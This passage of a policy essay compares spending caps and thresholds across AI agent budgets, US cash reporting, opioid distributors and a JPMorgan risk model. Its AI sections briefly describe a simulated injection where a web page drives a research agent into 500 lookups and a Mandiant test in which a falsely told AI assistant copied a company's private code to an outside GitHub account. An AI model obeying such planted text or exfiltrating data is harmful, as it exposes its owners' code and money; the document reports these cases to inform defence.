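| Images or other media multiply the cost | 6 |

These counts are rough, because when a second person sorted the entries independently, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much better, at 0.84, on whether an entry described a fault or a feature request. Entries of the same kind also vary widely. In one case of growing text, a component that observed an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call, so even a monitor that checked the total after every call would have been too late.

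A simple running total can miss overspending when an agent delegates work. Suppose an agent with $10 left starts two helpers, and both read the balance before either has spent anything. Each reads a balance of $10, so together they can spend $20. In the inequality from the first section, K has gone from 1 to 2, although no one intended to open a second account.

Khan's tool prevents this with a feature of Rust, the programming language it is written in. Rust can treat a budget as an object that only one part of a program holds at a time. Once the agent has divided its $10 between the helpers, the program can no longer spend the original $10. If a programmer writes code that tries to, the program won't compile, so it can't run. In a test of this fault, an unprotected program overspent in all 30 runs and the Rust version in none. A carefully written counter in Python, a more common language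 for agents, also never overspent. The advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't leave out the protection by accident.

Khan acknowledges that a working cap limits the cost of all eight kinds of failure but leaves their causes in place. An agent that keeps retrying will do so until the money runs out, leaving the job unfinished. The Rust feature removes the cause of only one kind, the lack of any budget feature, which accounts for 12 of the 110 entries. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, so their developers would have to rebuild the tool in another language and lose the compiler's guarantee.

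### Choosing which total to cap

A spending ceiling can be perfectly enforced and still apply to the wrong total. OWASP (2026), a community project on software security, lists the ten main risks of applications built on language models. According to SC Media, "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026. One example is a long conversation, where the model has to process the earlier turns again at each new turn, so each turn tends to cost more than the one before. OWASP puts the cost at about $0.001 for the first turn and about $0.50 by turn 100. Many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars, even though every request stays within its limit.

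If the cost per request rises in a straight line between OWASP's two figures, a session of 100 turns costs about $25, and 20 such sessions cost about $500. A cap of $1 per request would allow all 2,000 requests, since the most expensive one costs $0.50. With a separate cap on each request, K is 2,000 and the bound on spending is $2,000. A cap of $10 per session would lower the bound for the same 20 sessions to $200, plus whatever the last call in each session adds.

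The security company Forcepoint simulated a related attack, in which a web page keeps suggesting more topics for a research agent to look up. An unprotected agent made 500 lookups at a simulated cost of $10, while an agent with several limits stopped after one lookup, which cost two cents. Forcepoint chose both the number of lookups and the price of each, so the $10 is not an estimate of real losses. The company told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in practice.

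The best unit for a spending cap depends on how spending might multiply. A cap on each run stops a loop within that run, but a faulty scheduler can start a new run every minute. A cap on each session has the same weakness if an agent can open more sessions. A cap on each user covers all of that person's runs and sessions, but one forgotten agent may use up the allowance and stop the person's useful work. Forcepoint recommends a cap on each API key, the password that a program uses to call a service. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but if a department shares one key, a single runaway agent can use up the allowance for everyone.

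Companies can combine these limits. PayPal's gateway, for instance, supports budgets for individual users and for parts of the organisation. If 100 employees may each spend $20 a day and their department may spend $1,000 a day, the department can't reach the $2,000 that the personal limits alone would allow, and one employee's agent can't use more than about $20 of the shared budget.

An AI company that sells to the public has less control over the number of accounts, and a limit on each account does not cap the total for anyone who can keep opening new ones. According to SC Media, Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of querying its Claude models on a large scale to train their own.

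### Harm that costs little

A ceiling on model costs limits the bill well if the meter is up to date and the unit is broad enough. It gives much less protection against harm that takes only a few cheap calls, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Leaking files can be just as cheap. In a security test that Help Net Security describes, Mandiant's testers told a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub account. The assistant copied the company's private code there. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the copying did not look unusual. A spend ceiling low enough to prevent it would probably have prevented the assistant's normal work too.

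*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) lists runaway actions that exhaust a budget as one of ten classes of threat from agents, separate from harmful tool use and data theft.

Purchases fall in between, because the money spent is itself part of the harm. If an agent can pay with a stored credit card, a ceiling on tokens does not count what the agent buys, and the loss belongs in U. A separate ceiling of $50 a day on the card does count purchases. The agent might still buy a $30 item that nobody wanted, but the owner knows the most it can spend in a day. An owner who wants to avoid even that mistake needs to approve each purchase before the agent pays.

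Cheap calls can also create expensive work for people. Contrast Security, which sells security software, used an AI model to search 1.8 million lines of code for weaknesses. The scan cost $315 in tokens and produced 3,560 findings. The company estimated that having an engineer on $150,000 a year spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast has a commercial reason to stress this cost, and a company could check only the most serious findings. But a $500 ceiling on the scanner would have allowed the whole scan and would not have counted the engineer's time.

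## The $10,000 cash-reporting threshold in banking

A bank in the United States has to file a report with the government whenever someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. So do casinos and money services businesses, which cash checks, exchange currency and transfer money. The threshold triggers a report but doesn't cap the transaction, so the customer can still go ahead. The report gives investigators a record of who handled the cash.

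The Bank Secrecy Act, which created the cash-reporting duty, calls for reports that are highly useful to law enforcement but sets no figure. The Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. Adjusted for inflation, that was about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

Inflation has greatly lowered the $10,000 threshold in real terms, although no one decided to lower it. Institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. If the Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

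### Splitting deposits to avoid a report

The bank must file the report, but in 1986 Congress made it a federal crime for customers to split transactions to avoid one. This crime is called structuring.

Splitting the cash raises K or T in the inequality from the first section. The threshold applies to one person's cash at one institution on one business day, so using more people, institutions or days allows more cash to go unreported. If banks did nothing but check deposits against the threshold, a customer could deposit exactly $10,000 on each of 250 business days, or $2.5 million a year, without triggering a report.

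Since 1987 the Treasury has required banks to add up a day's transactions when they know that the same person made them or benefits from them. This covers deposits at different branches and cash machines. But banks disagree about how much they have to find out about who is behind a transaction. One large bank told GAO that it records who brought in the cash if the amount is $500 or more. Three others record nothing about that person below $10,000.

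Banks must also report suspicious transactions, a duty that depends more on judgement than on counting. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects both kinds of report, explains in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that the duty covers transactions that total at least $5,000 and that the bank has reason to suspect. These include transactions designed to avoid a cash report. The customer with 250 deposits of $10,000 would probably appear in a suspicious activity report within weeks.

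Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. This is GAO's closest measure of bunching under $10,000, but it is a weak one because it also depends on how readily banks suspect their customers. The cash reports can't show bunching because they leave out every transaction below that amount.

Many of the investigators GAO interviewed consider it useful that criminals try to stay under the threshold, because the steps they take to do so make them easier to catch in other ways. If the investigators are right, the threshold can help them even when banks file no cash report.

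### How much investigators use the reports

The security scan in the previous section produced more findings than engineers had time to check, and cash reports have a similar problem. Institutions filed about 167 million of them from fiscal year 2014 to 2023. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3% of those reports, whether through FinCEN's portal or their internal systems. Even of the reports filed in 2014, they had opened only 7.6% through the portal after nine years.

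These percentages could be too high or too low. One agency's system records a report as opened when it merely appears on a page with other information, while FinCEN's portal shows some details in its search results without recording the report as opened.

The reports may also be useful if only a low percentage of them are ever used. As with entries in a phone book, investigators can't know in advance which ones they will need. They search the reports by a suspect's name or date of birth. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every case. Officials described a benefits fraud and several tax frauds that the reports had helped them detect.

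There is much less evidence about results. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, traced an average of about 35 cases a year to cash reports from 2020 to 2022. Institutions filed nearly 17 million reports in an average year of that decade, or one such case for every 480,000 reports. This ratio understates the reports' value, because few other agencies keep such figures and the reports more often help with cases already open. But an estimated 64% of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

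FinCEN's estimates work out to a cost of about $3.40 per report, but several banks and credit unions gave figures from $10 to $81. For 20.9 million reports a year, the total would be about $71 million at $3.40 each, or $209 million at $10 each.

Raising the threshold would save much of this money, but it would remove reports that investigators read along with those that nobody reads. A threshold of $20,000 would have eliminated 65% of the reports filed in 2023, but more than half of the reports that agencies opened that year were for $20,000 or less. Investigators were only slightly more likely to open reports of large amounts. They opened 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below.

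The type of business seems to be at least as informative. Agencies opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses but 1.5% of reports that named gas stations. IRS investigators, who oppose a higher threshold, support exempting more ordinary cash businesses that banks consider low-risk. Banks can already exempt some customers, but large banks told GAO they rarely do, because exempting a customer takes more work than filing the reports.

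### TD Bank filed the reports and the laundering continued

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that covered money laundering, inaccurate cash reports and a failure to maintain proper controls. It and its American parent company agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3 billion.

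The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) describe several laundering networks. Da Ying Sze ran the largest, which moved about $474 million through the bank from January 2018 to February 2021. He carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in accounts belonging to other people or to shell companies. He then moved the money out by wire transfer and bank check.

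Sze made little effort to stay under the threshold. On 21 July 2020 he handled $372,000 in cash at a branch in midtown Manhattan while the account's official owner sat in the background. He handled another $290,000 at a second branch the same day.

The bank filed cash reports on Sze's network, but in 564 of them, covering $412.9 million, it failed to name him as the person who brought in the money. These reports averaged about $732,000 each, more than 70 times the threshold. The bank's software filled in the account holder's details automatically, and employees regularly left them unchanged. An investigator who searched for Sze by name would not have found these reports.

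Many people at the bank noticed anyway. After seeing the network buy more than $1 million in bank checks with cash in one day, a branch employee asked how that was not money laundering. A colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Sze had also given employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

Some employees warned the bank's anti-money-laundering staff. That team was understaffed and had a backlog, so it told branches to stop sending repeat warnings about certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the customers' behaviour changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. The official responsible for compliance received regular summaries that singled out accounts in the network, but she did not read them carefully because she wrongly assumed that other executives were receiving them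 too.

The threshold worked only in the sense that the bank filed a form when the cash exceeded $10,000. The form did not name Sze, and the laundering continued. In this case, a lower threshold would only have produced more forms that omitted his name.

### Alerts that almost nothing could trigger

Besides filing reports, TD Bank used software that raised an alert when an account's activity matched a rule. Around 2011 the bank switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. Prosecutors calculate that one of these rules would have produced 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze's network controlled, and another 161 on an account where a different network, posing as a jewelry business, deposited more than $122 million in cash.

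The software also did not check most kinds of payment, so 92% of the bank's transactions from January 2018 to April 2024, worth $18.3 trillion, went unchecked. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, and the transactions carried a mixture of lower and higher risks, according to the charges. The three networks laundered about $671 million, a tiny fraction of the total.

In one case the bank set alert thresholds that its own payment cap made nearly impossible to reach. Customers could send up to $10,000 in any 30 days through Zelle, a payment app. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle to two existing rules, which raised an alert if someone received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Under the cap, Zelle payments alone could never trigger the first condition, and a customer could trigger the second only by sending over 90% of the 30-day limit in five days. The bank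 still told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

Another limit failed because employees did not enforce it. The bank allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but one network obtained as many as 46 for a single account. With that many cards, the network could withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account, mostly in Colombia. Five employees opened accounts for this kind of laundering, which moved over $39 million to Colombia in 194,940 withdrawals. The withdrawals averaged about $200, far too little for any single one to attract attention.

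The bank did obey a limit on its own spending, and this helped the launderers. Its executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. Managers postponed new alert rules to save money, and nearly all the changes they made to existing rules reduced the number of alerts.

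The bank was also slow to close accounts it had already judged too risky. From 2018 to 2021, closures took nearly four months on average, and the account holders moved another $5.16 billion through the bank in the meantime. Not all of this was criminal money, but $168 million of it went through accounts in two of the laundering networks.

Better cash reports would have helped investigators identify Sze, but someone would still have had to act on them to stop him. FinCEN, which imposed its own $1.3 billion penalty, found that the bank had also failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

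### When the money is lawful

The law can also punish people who have caused no harm. Suppose a restaurant owner takes in $12,000 in cash over a weekend and doesn't want to give the government her personal details, so she deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday. She earned the money honestly and pays her taxes, but splitting the deposit to avoid a report is a federal crime.

Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal information cancel a large transaction or split it up. The bank must then file a suspicious activity report, which includes the customer's details, describes what she did, and is more incriminating than the report she was avoiding.

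In the inequality, r is zero for the restaurant's cash. Congress criminalised structuring because criminals could otherwise easily get around the threshold, but the offence is avoiding the report, so it also covers harmless money. Structuring is also easier to prove than the crime that produced the money, which gives agencies a reason to pursue the wrong people.

The government could also seize the deposits. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 restricted the IRS's power to do this. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it up to hide some other crime. This connects seizure to the underlying harm again, but structuring lawful money is still an offence.

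A higher threshold would also protect people like the restaurant owner, since she would have no reason to split $12,000 under a limit of $30,000. It would do less for someone with $35,000 from the sale of a boat. But it would let a launderer deposit three times as much in a day before the bank had to file a cash report. Department of Homeland Security investigators also told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it.

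### A lower threshold near the border

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving toward looser reporting requirements for banks, according to *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026). The American Bankers Association, which lobbies for the industry, wants the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold raised to at least $30,000.

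Bessent is also considering whether reporting requirements should reflect how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That could mean far fewer reports on a restaurant with a 20-year-old account. But some of the accounts Sze used at TD Bank had operated without suspicious activity before he took them over, so an old account can also be useful to a launderer.

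On 2 September, FinCEN renewed an order that lowers the threshold to $1,000 for money services businesses near the Mexican border. FinCEN has issued such orders since early 2025 as part of the administration's campaign against drug cartels, and each can last up to 180 days. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest* (2026), the latest order runs until 1 March 2027 and covers certain ZIP codes in five Texas counties and three in New Mexico. Businesses there must report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, in addition to the usual reports above $10,000.

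Choosing these businesses makes some sense because investigators open their reports more often than banks' reports. The new reports might also show whether customers keep transactions just under $10,000, which the ordinary reports can't. But the new reports give customers a reason to stay under $1,000 instead, and FinCEN is already encouraging businesses to report transactions that appear to have been split for that purpose.

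Launderers can also move their transactions to businesses outside the order. It does not cover banks, or money services businesses in other ZIP codes, so a launderer might only have to travel a few miles. People running ordinary errands are less likely to make the trip. A worker who cashes a $1,200 paycheck at a covered business will appear in a federal database, while someone who withdraws $9,000 from a bank next door usually will not.

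## Limits that the limited party could change: opioid distributors and a JPMorgan trading desk

Banks can't change the Treasury's $10,000 threshold for cash reports, but American drug distributors set their own thresholds. These companies buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Federal law requires them to watch for suspicious orders of controlled substances, which are drugs, such as opioid painkillers, that the law restricts because people misuse them. An order is suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or departs from the pharmacy's normal pattern. The distributor must report it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can then investigate possible diversion, the leakage of drugs from the pharmacy to people with no medical need for them.

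The law does not set a number of pills that makes an order suspicious. *Cardinal Health’s Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP) Overview* (Lindahl and Watson, 2024) quotes DEA guidance from 2023 that leaves each distributor to decide whether to use thresholds and how high to set them. A distributor earns money on the orders it ships, so any threshold it chooses is a limit on its own sales.

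### McKesson's monitoring programme

McKesson is the largest drug distributor in the United States. Fry (2017), in *Following the Pills*, reports that it delivered a third of all medicines in North America. In 2008 McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. It did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to build a new monitoring system.

The system gave each pharmacy a monthly threshold for each type of controlled drug. Suppose a pharmacy has a threshold of 10,000 oxycodone pills and has already bought 9,800 this month. An order for 500 more would bring the total to 10,300, so someone at McKesson would have to find out why. But if McKesson raises the threshold to 12,000 before the order arrives, the order goes through without any questions. The company has then raised C in the inequality from the first section, the one term that a cap is supposed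 to fix.

McKesson's distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances from June 2008 to May 2013. It reported 16 of them as suspicious, all from one pharmacy that McKesson had already stopped supplying.

McKesson told Fry that it had designed the programme to find suspicious customers rather than suspicious orders. Its staff put a pharmacy through three levels of review. If they concluded it was suspicious, they cut it off and sent the DEA a few of its orders as examples. The company says it explained this approach to the DEA in 2008 and heard no objection for years. The DEA says it never formally approves such programmes.

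Investigators open very few of the cash reports that banks file, so a distributor could reasonably prefer to send a few well-researched cases. But that doesn't explain why the Aurora centre found only one suspicious customer in nearly five years. DEA agents inspected the centre in March 2013. From June to November, it reported 2,447 suspicious orders, many of them months or years old, and stopped supplying more than 20 independent pharmacies.

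The late reports show that the programme had let through many orders that McKesson itself later considered suspicious, but they don't show how many of the pills people misused.

One case has better evidence of harm. From 2008 to 2011, the amount of 30-milligram oxycodone that McKesson supplied to Platte Valley Family Pharmacy in Brighton, Colorado, rose by 1,469%. McKesson did not report the pharmacy's orders at the time. Colorado later charged the pharmacy's manager, Jeffrey Clawson, and 14 others with running an oxycodone ring, and Clawson was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Fry says McKesson supplied the ring unwittingly.

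### Allegations and admissions

In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, then a record for a case of this kind, to settle a second set of claims. According to the DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement For Failure To Report*, the government alleged that the Aurora centre had repeatedly raised pharmacies' thresholds to avoid having to report orders. It alleged that the centre did this at pharmacies' request, but also without being asked when it saw that a pharmacy was approaching its threshold. The government also alleged that McKesson had set some thresholds so high from the start that the pharmacy would never reach them.

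Fry adds that investigators accused the centre of sometimes shipping more than its thresholds allowed without a proper review. They also thought some of the reasons given for raising thresholds were weak, such as the Fourth of July holiday or the closure of a nearby pharmacy years earlier. They believed McKesson was using its threshold reviews as a sales tool.

McKesson denied these allegations. It told Fry that only its regulatory staff could raise a threshold and that their pay had never depended on sales of controlled substances.

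Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the government's claims. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2017) lists those claims separately from McKesson's admissions. McKesson partly conceded the claim that it failed to report suspicious orders, acknowledging that at various times since 2009 it had not identified or reported certain orders that it should have recognised as suspicious. The admission doesn't mention thresholds, so the claim that McKesson raised them to avoid reports remains an allegation.

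The civil penalty for failing to maintain a proper reporting system is at most $10,000 per violation, so $150 million equals the maximum for 15,000 violations. McKesson also had to suspend sales of controlled substances from centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida, in stages over several years. It also had to pay for an independent monitor, the first in a civil settlement under this law.

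### New rules for setting thresholds

A much larger settlement with most of the states followed. Its terms, in *Injunctive Relief* (2022), bind McKesson and its two main competitors, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), for ten years. Several of the terms address the practices the government had alleged at Aurora.

A distributor may no longer contact a pharmacy to suggest that it request a higher threshold or to warn it that it is approaching its current one. If a pharmacy asks for an increase, the distributor's compliance staff must obtain its reasons, review three months of its dispensing data, and visit the pharmacy if necessary. They must record why they approve any increase. Sales staff may not take part in the decision, and their pay may not fall because the compliance staff cut a customer's supply. Each year, an independent monitor reviews how each distributor sets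 its thresholds.

The settlement also turns the thresholds into caps. Under McKesson's original programme, an order above the threshold was supposed to prompt a review, but the new terms require the distributor to block the order and report it.

The rules also govern how distributors calculate thresholds. A pharmacy's past orders alone are a poor guide, because a pharmacy can raise its own limit by ordering more each month. Platte Valley's growth averaged about 8% a month over three years. If a distributor had set the threshold at 120% of the average for the previous three months, a pharmacy growing steadily at that rate would never have reached it, because each month's orders would have been only about 116% of that average.

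The settlement therefore requires distributors to consider a pharmacy's size and similar pharmacies in the region, as well as the pharmacy's own history, when setting its limit. This makes it harder for a pharmacy to raise its own limit. However, distributors estimate size partly from the volume of uncontrolled medicines, so a pharmacy that stocked up on cheap antibiotics might look larger than it was. And if a region is full of suspicious pharmacies, a distributor may conclude that their orders are normal.

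Distributors must also look for warning signs that don't depend on a pharmacy's total, such as many customers who pay cash or live far away, or a few doctors who write most of the opioid prescriptions. These signs are more closely tied to the harm than the number of pills is, and a pharmacy can't remove them by getting its threshold raised.

### Buying from several distributors

Even a well-chosen threshold covers only one distributor's sales. If three distributors each allow a pharmacy 10,000 pills a month, the pharmacy can raise K by splitting its orders among them, and buy 30,000 while each distributor sees a customer within its limit.

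The settlement's remedy is a clearinghouse, a shared database that an outside company runs. The three distributors send it their sales records, and each can see a pharmacy's total purchases but not who the other sellers are. They also report pharmacies they have cut off because of concerns about diversion, so that a pharmacy can't move its business to another distributor unnoticed. The three agreed to contribute $39 million over ten years.

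A shared total helps only if the distributors use it. The settlement requires them to consider including other distributors' sales when they set thresholds, but not to follow a common limit. It provides for a common limit in a later phase, in which the clearinghouse would set thresholds for everyone and check orders before shipment. Any of the three distributors may decline to join that phase. The clearinghouse also has no data on sales by distributors that don't take part, and the settlement states that its reports may be incomplete for this reason.

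McKesson says its programme now employs about 90 people, including former DEA investigators and pharmacists. The programme blocks orders that reach a threshold and reports them to the DEA and state agencies.

### Patients with valid prescriptions

Pharmacists and patients have complained that the stricter limits also block medicine for people who need it. A threshold applies to a pharmacy's total, which doesn't show whether the next pill is for a cancer patient or for someone who plans to sell it.

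Cardinal can cancel an order from a pharmacy that it has no particular reason to distrust. According to Lindahl and Watson, the company automatically cancels orders above a threshold, and a report about a cancelled order does not mean that it suspects diversion. If Cardinal does suspect diversion, it stops supplying the pharmacy with controlled substances altogether.

Suppose a pharmacy has bought 9,800 of the 10,000 pills its distributor's limit allows when a hospice opens nearby and new patients arrive with valid prescriptions. The pharmacy orders 500 more. If the distributor cancels the entire order, the pharmacy doesn't receive even the 200 pills left under the limit. It can request a higher limit, but the review takes time while patients are in pain.

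The pharmacist can't plan around the threshold either, because the settlement forbids distributors to tell pharmacies what it is. Cardinal also keeps secret when the monthly count restarts. This secrecy stops a dishonest pharmacy from ordering up to just below the threshold, although a pharmacy can still learn roughly where the threshold is from its cancelled orders. It also prevents honest pharmacists from knowing how much medicine they can still order that month.

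It is also hard to know whom to complain to. The pharmacist can blame the distributor, which can cite its settlement with the states. The DEA, which enforces the law on suspicious orders, says it has no part in setting thresholds.

A distributor could reduce the damage by holding an order for a quick review instead of cancelling it, or by shipping the part that fits under the threshold. Quick reviews would require enough staff to answer within hours. Partial shipments would give a dishonest pharmacy a few more pills each month, but its total would stay within the limit the distributor had already set.

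### Fewer prescriptions, more deaths

The amount of prescription opioids sold in the United States nearly quadrupled after 1999, according to government figures that Fry cites. By 2014, pharmacies and clinics were dispensing enough to give every adult a bottle of pills. Prescribing had already begun to fall by then and has fallen a long way since. Drug overdose deaths still rose for most of the following decade, reached record levels in the early 2020s, and dropped sharply only in 2024.

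Much of the rise came from illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. Traffickers make it and sell it on the street, so it never passes through a distributor's warehouse or counts toward a pharmacy's threshold. It belongs in U in the inequality.

Total deaths can't show whether the limits failed, or whether they caused the deaths by driving people from pills to fentanyl. In a hypothetical state, 1,000 people a year die from prescription opioids and 200 from illicit ones. Ten years after distributors tighten their thresholds, the figures are 600 and 1,500, so total deaths have risen from 1,200 to 2,100.

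The state's totals would be the same whether the thresholds save lives overall or cause more deaths than they prevent. Suppose the thresholds account for the whole fall in deaths from prescription opioids, which is 400 a year. If fentanyl would have arrived anyway and killed the same 1,500 people, the thresholds save 400 lives a year. But if 500 of those 1,500 people turned to street drugs only because they could no longer get pills, and would otherwise have lived, the thresholds cause 100 more deaths a year than they prevent.

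The timing makes the effect of the thresholds even harder to isolate. McKesson introduced them in 2008, when opioid sales were still rising, and the national settlement imposed stricter ones about ten years after prescribing had started to fall. In the meantime, medical guidelines became more cautious, states built databases that let doctors check a patient's other prescriptions, and prosecutors closed clinics that sold prescriptions for cash. Any of these changes could have reduced the supply of pills even if distributors had blocked no orders.

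A better test would compare areas where the main distributor tightened its thresholds early with similar areas where it tightened them later. It would count deaths from prescription opioids and from fentanyl separately, and follow patients who lost their supply. It would also have to account for pharmacies that switched to a more lenient distributor.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

A company can also gain room under a limit by changing how it measures what the limit covers, as JPMorgan did in early 2012. The trading desk was part of the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The desk held a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts.

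In January the office's measured risk exceeded its limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new risk model, developed within the same office, that showed much less risk for the same positions. The desk was then back within its limit and kept adding to its position. Over the following months it lost billions of dollars. In 2013 a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of the losses.

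The limit was on value at risk, a common estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a short time. If a portfolio's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 95% level, the model predicts a loss of less than $10 million on 95 days out of 100. It doesn't predict the losses on the other five days, any of which could be $11 million or $1 billion.

In the simplest version, the calculation needs only the size of the position, V, and its volatility, s, a measure of how much its price typically moves in a day. If daily price changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, then at the 95% level:

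value at risk = 1.645 × s × V

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, which puts 5% of days more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. JPMorgan's models were far more complicated, but this simple version shows how a new model creates room under a limit. Suppose a desk has a limit of $20 million and the old model estimates its portfolio's volatility at 1% a day. A new model uses data from a calmer period and estimates 0.5%.

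| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated daily volatility | 1% | 0.5% |
| Value at risk of a $1 billion position | $16.5 million | $8.2 million |
| Share of the $20 million limit in use | 82% | 41% |
| Largest position the limit allows | $1.22 billion | $2.43 billion |
| Loss on that largest position if its price falls 3% | $36 million | $73 million |

The limit stays at $20 million, but the desk can now hold twice as much. If the old volatility estimate was right, the desk can also lose twice as much on a bad day. In the inequality, the counted unit is a dollar of measured risk. C has not changed, but each counted dollar now represents twice as large a position, so r has doubled.

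If a distributor raises a pharmacy's threshold from 10,000 pills to 12,000, anyone who compares this month's limit with last month's can see the change. But when the bank in the example changes its model, the limit stays the same and the share of it in use falls from 82% to 41%, so a supervisor who looks only at that percentage will think the desk has become safer.

If a threshold counts every oxycodone pill equally, a pharmacy can switch from 5-milligram to 30-milligram pills and sell six times as much of the drug under the same limit. Cardinal partly guards against this by setting separate limits for products with a higher risk of diversion.

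### Independent control of the cap and the gauge

Limits and measurements both have to change eventually. A pharmacy whose only competitor closes will need more medicine, and a bank's old model may overstate risk because it doesn't account for two positions that offset each other. The difficulty is that the people who want a looser limit often have the best information about whether they should get it, since pharmacies know their patients and traders know their positions.

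Someone who gains nothing from extra sales should decide whether to raise the cap, and someone outside the company should be able to see every increase. The national settlement achieves much of this by excluding sales staff from these decisions and requiring written reasons and a monitor. But the compliance staff still work for the distributor, which loses money when they refuse an increase.

Delaying any increase in a threshold until the following month would also help, because a distributor could not then raise the threshold to avoid reviewing an order that was about to exceed it. Patients could suffer during the delay, so distributors would need an exception for emergencies, with a review afterwards. The settlement already lets distributors adjust thresholds in a declared emergency.

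The method used to measure compliance with a limit needs its own check, because someone who approves only changes to the limit would not have reviewed JPMorgan's change to its model. The bank already had staff who reviewed new models, and they approved this one. To be independent, reviewers also need time and data to test the model themselves, and the authority to refuse it even when a trading desk is over its limit and pressing for a decision.

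One way to test the model is to compare its predictions with actual results. At the 95% level, losses should exceed value at risk on about one day in 20. If real volatility is twice the estimate, as in the example, they will exceed it on about one day in five. Over a month of 20 trading days, the reviewers would then expect about four such losses instead of one. Four could still be bad luck, but they would be enough reason to keep the old model until there was more data.

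The bank can also adjust the limit whenever it changes the model. If the new model halves the measured risk of the same position, the bank can cut the limit from $20 million to $10 million on the same day, which keeps the desk's maximum position at $1.22 billion. If the desk's managers think the old model was too cautious, they can ask for a higher limit, and someone then has to decide openly whether the desk should take a larger position.

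A second limit, on the size of the position, would guard against errors in any model. With a size limit of $1.5 billion, the desk in the example could not have reached $2.43 billion, whatever the new model estimated. But a size limit treats $1 billion of government bonds the same as $1 billion of risky derivatives, so the bank would need a separate limit for each type of position. Traders might then look for a type that had no limit.

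## Truck drivers' hours and the electronic logging rule

Federal law limits how long American truck drivers may drive, but for decades most of them recorded their own hours in a paper logbook, much as JPMorgan's trading office built the model that measured its own risk. In December 2017 the government began requiring a device that records driving time automatically. Drivers then broke the limit much less often, but those most affected by the rule did not have fewer crashes. Some researchers think these drivers drove faster to make up for the lost hours.

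### What the hours limit counts

After 10 hours off duty, a truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. A driver who starts work at 6 a.m. must stop driving by 8 p.m., even if they spent half the day waiting at a warehouse.

The limit exists to prevent crashes by tired drivers. Regulators count hours because they have no simple test for fatigue like the one for alcohol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). By one estimate, up to 20% of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but a National Academies panel concluded that there is too little information for a reliable figure. Crash investigators are reluctant to list fatigue as a factor, partly because they may have to defend that judgement in court.

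Fatigue depends on the time of day and how well a driver has slept over several nights, as well as on hours worked. The law can't ensure that drivers sleep during their required time off. In June 2014 a truck hit a limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan, killing one passenger. Before his shift began, the truck driver had driven 12 hours in his own car from Georgia to Delaware, and none of that time counted toward the limit.

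Long-haul drivers usually earn by the mile or by the load, so they have a reason to drive as long as they can. They lose income whenever a warehouse keeps them waiting, and federal law does not entitle them to overtime pay. With a paper log, a driver could work extra hours and write down false ones. In surveys, 40% to 75% of commercial drivers admitted breaking the limit on hours, depending on how the survey defined a violation.

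### The device and the official forecast

An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. Inspectors can read the record at the roadside. The rule did not change the limit on drivers' hours, but it made violations much harder to hide. Enforcement was light from 18 December 2017 and became strict on 1 April 2018.

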